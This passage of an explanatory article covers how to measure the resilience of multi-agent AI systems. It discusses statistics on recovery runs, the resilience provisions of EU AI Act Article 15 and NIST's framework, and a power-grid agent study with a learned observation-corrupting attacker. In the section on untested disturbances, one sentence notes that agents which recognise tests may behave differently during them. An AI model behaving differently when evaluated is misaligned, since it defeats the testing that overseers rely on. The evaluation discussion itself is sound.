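Fifty runs also leave a wide margin of error when some of them fail. Birch recovered in 46 of 50 runs with eight newcomers, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true recovery rate is 81 to 98 per cent, so the result doesn't confirm that Birch meets the 90 per cent requirement. In the larger orchard game of Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues, agents with the combined reward ate the last apple in 6 of 50 runs, and the confidence interval for their true rate is about 5 to 24 per cent.

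Testing one trained team more times only makes the estimate for that team more precise. Training with the same settings but a different random seed may produce a team with a different threshold, so comparing training methods requires training several teams with each method and testing them all.

### What European law and NIST ask for

The European Commission's *AI Act* overview counts safety components of critical infrastructure among high-risk systems. *Article 15* of the European Union's Act requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies", in particular those that arise from interaction with people or other systems. A group of agents would encounter many faults of this kind.

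Article 15 gives neither a maximum recovery time nor a size of fault that a system must withstand, so it could refer to either of Holling's properties. It suggests achieving robustness through technical redundancy, including "backup or fail-safe plans". This is closer to engineering resilience, because Holling associated fail-safe design with efficiency and constancy. For systems that keep learning after release, the article also requires developers to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, a kind of feedback that could keep a harmful regime in place.

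Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires providers to declare a system's accuracy in its instructions for use but has no equivalent rule for resilience. It leaves measurement to benchmarks and methods that the Commission is to encourage. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in the article's provisions on robustness and cybersecurity.

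As of December 2026, Article 15 does not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the article without changing its wording. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, which include critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. For some of those products, the Commission may limit the article's requirements if the other laws protect people at least as well.

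The technical standards are also late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. Providers that want to test resilience therefore have to choose their own measures for now.

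The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes both of Holling's properties in its explanation of resilience. Its chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) lists "secure and resilient" among the characteristics of trustworthy AI. The framework's explanation, which myctrl.tools reproduces, counts a system as resilient if its "functions and structure" survive internal and external changes, which is close to the definition by Walker and colleagues. It then describes resilience as "the ability to return to normal function after an unexpected adverse event", which is recovery, though with no time limit.

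In its framework, NIST also expects systems to "degrade safely and gracefully" when necessary. Neither a recovery time nor a threshold measures this, but an evaluator can easily record the lowest level of function in each run as well. NIST sets no pass mark and lets each organisation decide how much risk management it needs, based on its own risk tolerance. NIST is revising the framework, so the quoted wording may change.

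### A power-grid agent under attack

*On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, by Timothy Tjhay, Ricardo Bessa and José Paulos, starts from the AI Act's wording and proposes metrics for robustness and resilience. They tested a single reinforcement learning agent that relieves overloaded lines in a small simulated power grid, and averaged the results over 35 episodes of up to four weeks each (8,064 five-minute steps).

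Three programs interfered with the measurements the agent received, but not with the grid itself. One produced random faults, such as missing readings, which lasted half an hour on average. Another changed readings by up to 10 per cent to make the agent's best action look worse. The third had learned by trial and error when and how to attack.

The agent's total reward and the time before the grid failed mostly stayed above 90 per cent of normal under the first two programs, except when a new random fault arose at every step. Both fell below 30 per cent under the learned attacker.

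The recovery times hardly reflect this difference. Tjhay and colleagues measured *restorative time*, the number of steps from the lowest reward after a disturbance to the highest reward after that. It averaged 518 steps under the learned attacker. With random faults, the agent recovered faster by this measure when faults were more frequent, averaging 527 steps when the chance of a new fault was 20 per cent per step and 405 when it was 100 per cent.

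The definition may explain part of this odd result. The highest later reward may be below normal, so even a partial recovery gets a restorative time. The definition also excludes steps after a grid failure, which leaves out the worst outcomes. Tjhay and colleagues report the lowest and highest rewards separately, but an evaluator who looked only at restorative time would miss the damage.

They also measured how closely the grid's state resembled its state in an undisturbed run. On this measure, restoration took 1,057 steps under the learned attacker, more than twice as long as under the 10 per cent changes and more than three times as long as under random faults at any frequency. This difference did not show in the recovery of reward, so finding it required recording the state as well.

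The study covers only part of the five-step test. Tjhay and colleagues varied how often random faults occurred but capped subtle changes to readings at 10 per cent, because grid operators' checks can miss changes up to that size. They did not withdraw an attacker to see whether the agent returned to normal. They left setting the pass marks to future work with grid decision-makers.

### Disturbances nobody listed and systems too costly to test

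If Tjhay and colleagues had tested the grid agent only against random faults and small changes to readings, it would have looked dependable. More runs would not have changed that, because the tests would still have left out the disturbance that mattered. Evaluators also can't assume that success against one disturbance carries over to another, since *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* found that it often doesn't.

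An evaluator can make the list of disturbances more complete by asking people who did not build the system to choose some of them, training an attacker to search for weaknesses, and adding every real incident. But nobody can calculate the chance of failure under a disturbance that nobody has thought of. The results also apply only if the agents behave in tests as they do in use, and agents that recognize tests may behave differently.

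Disturbances can also coincide, and the number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable. Five disturbances at five sizes, with 50 runs for each disturbance and size, take 1,250 runs per team. Testing every pair of different disturbances at every combination of sizes takes another 12,500.

Even testing disturbances one at a time can take a lot of computing time. The 82,620 experiments by Li and colleagues took about 230,000 hours on graphics processors, or about 26 years on a single processor. That total includes training but not a search for thresholds, because they tested most disturbances at only one strength for all agents and one for a single agent.

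An evaluator can save runs by making the disturbance larger after each recovery and smaller after each failure. The disturbance size then settles around the level at which about half the runs fail. This locates a threshold but provides little evidence about rare failures after small disturbances, which take many runs to measure.

Real systems can be hard to test even when computing power is plentiful. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues note that their score requires the evaluator to see the full state of the system and know when the disturbance began. An evaluator can easily get this information in a simulation, but the operator of a live service may not have any of it.

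Some systems, such as a national market full of AI sellers, have no spare copy that an evaluator could push to collapse. Testing a small replica helps, but its threshold may differ from the original's, since thresholds varied with group size in the naming-game and opinion experiments. Operators can also disturb a small part of the live system and stop well before function reaches its minimum. Such a trial gives a recovery time for mild disturbances and a lower bound on what that part can absorb, but it doesn't give the threshold itself.
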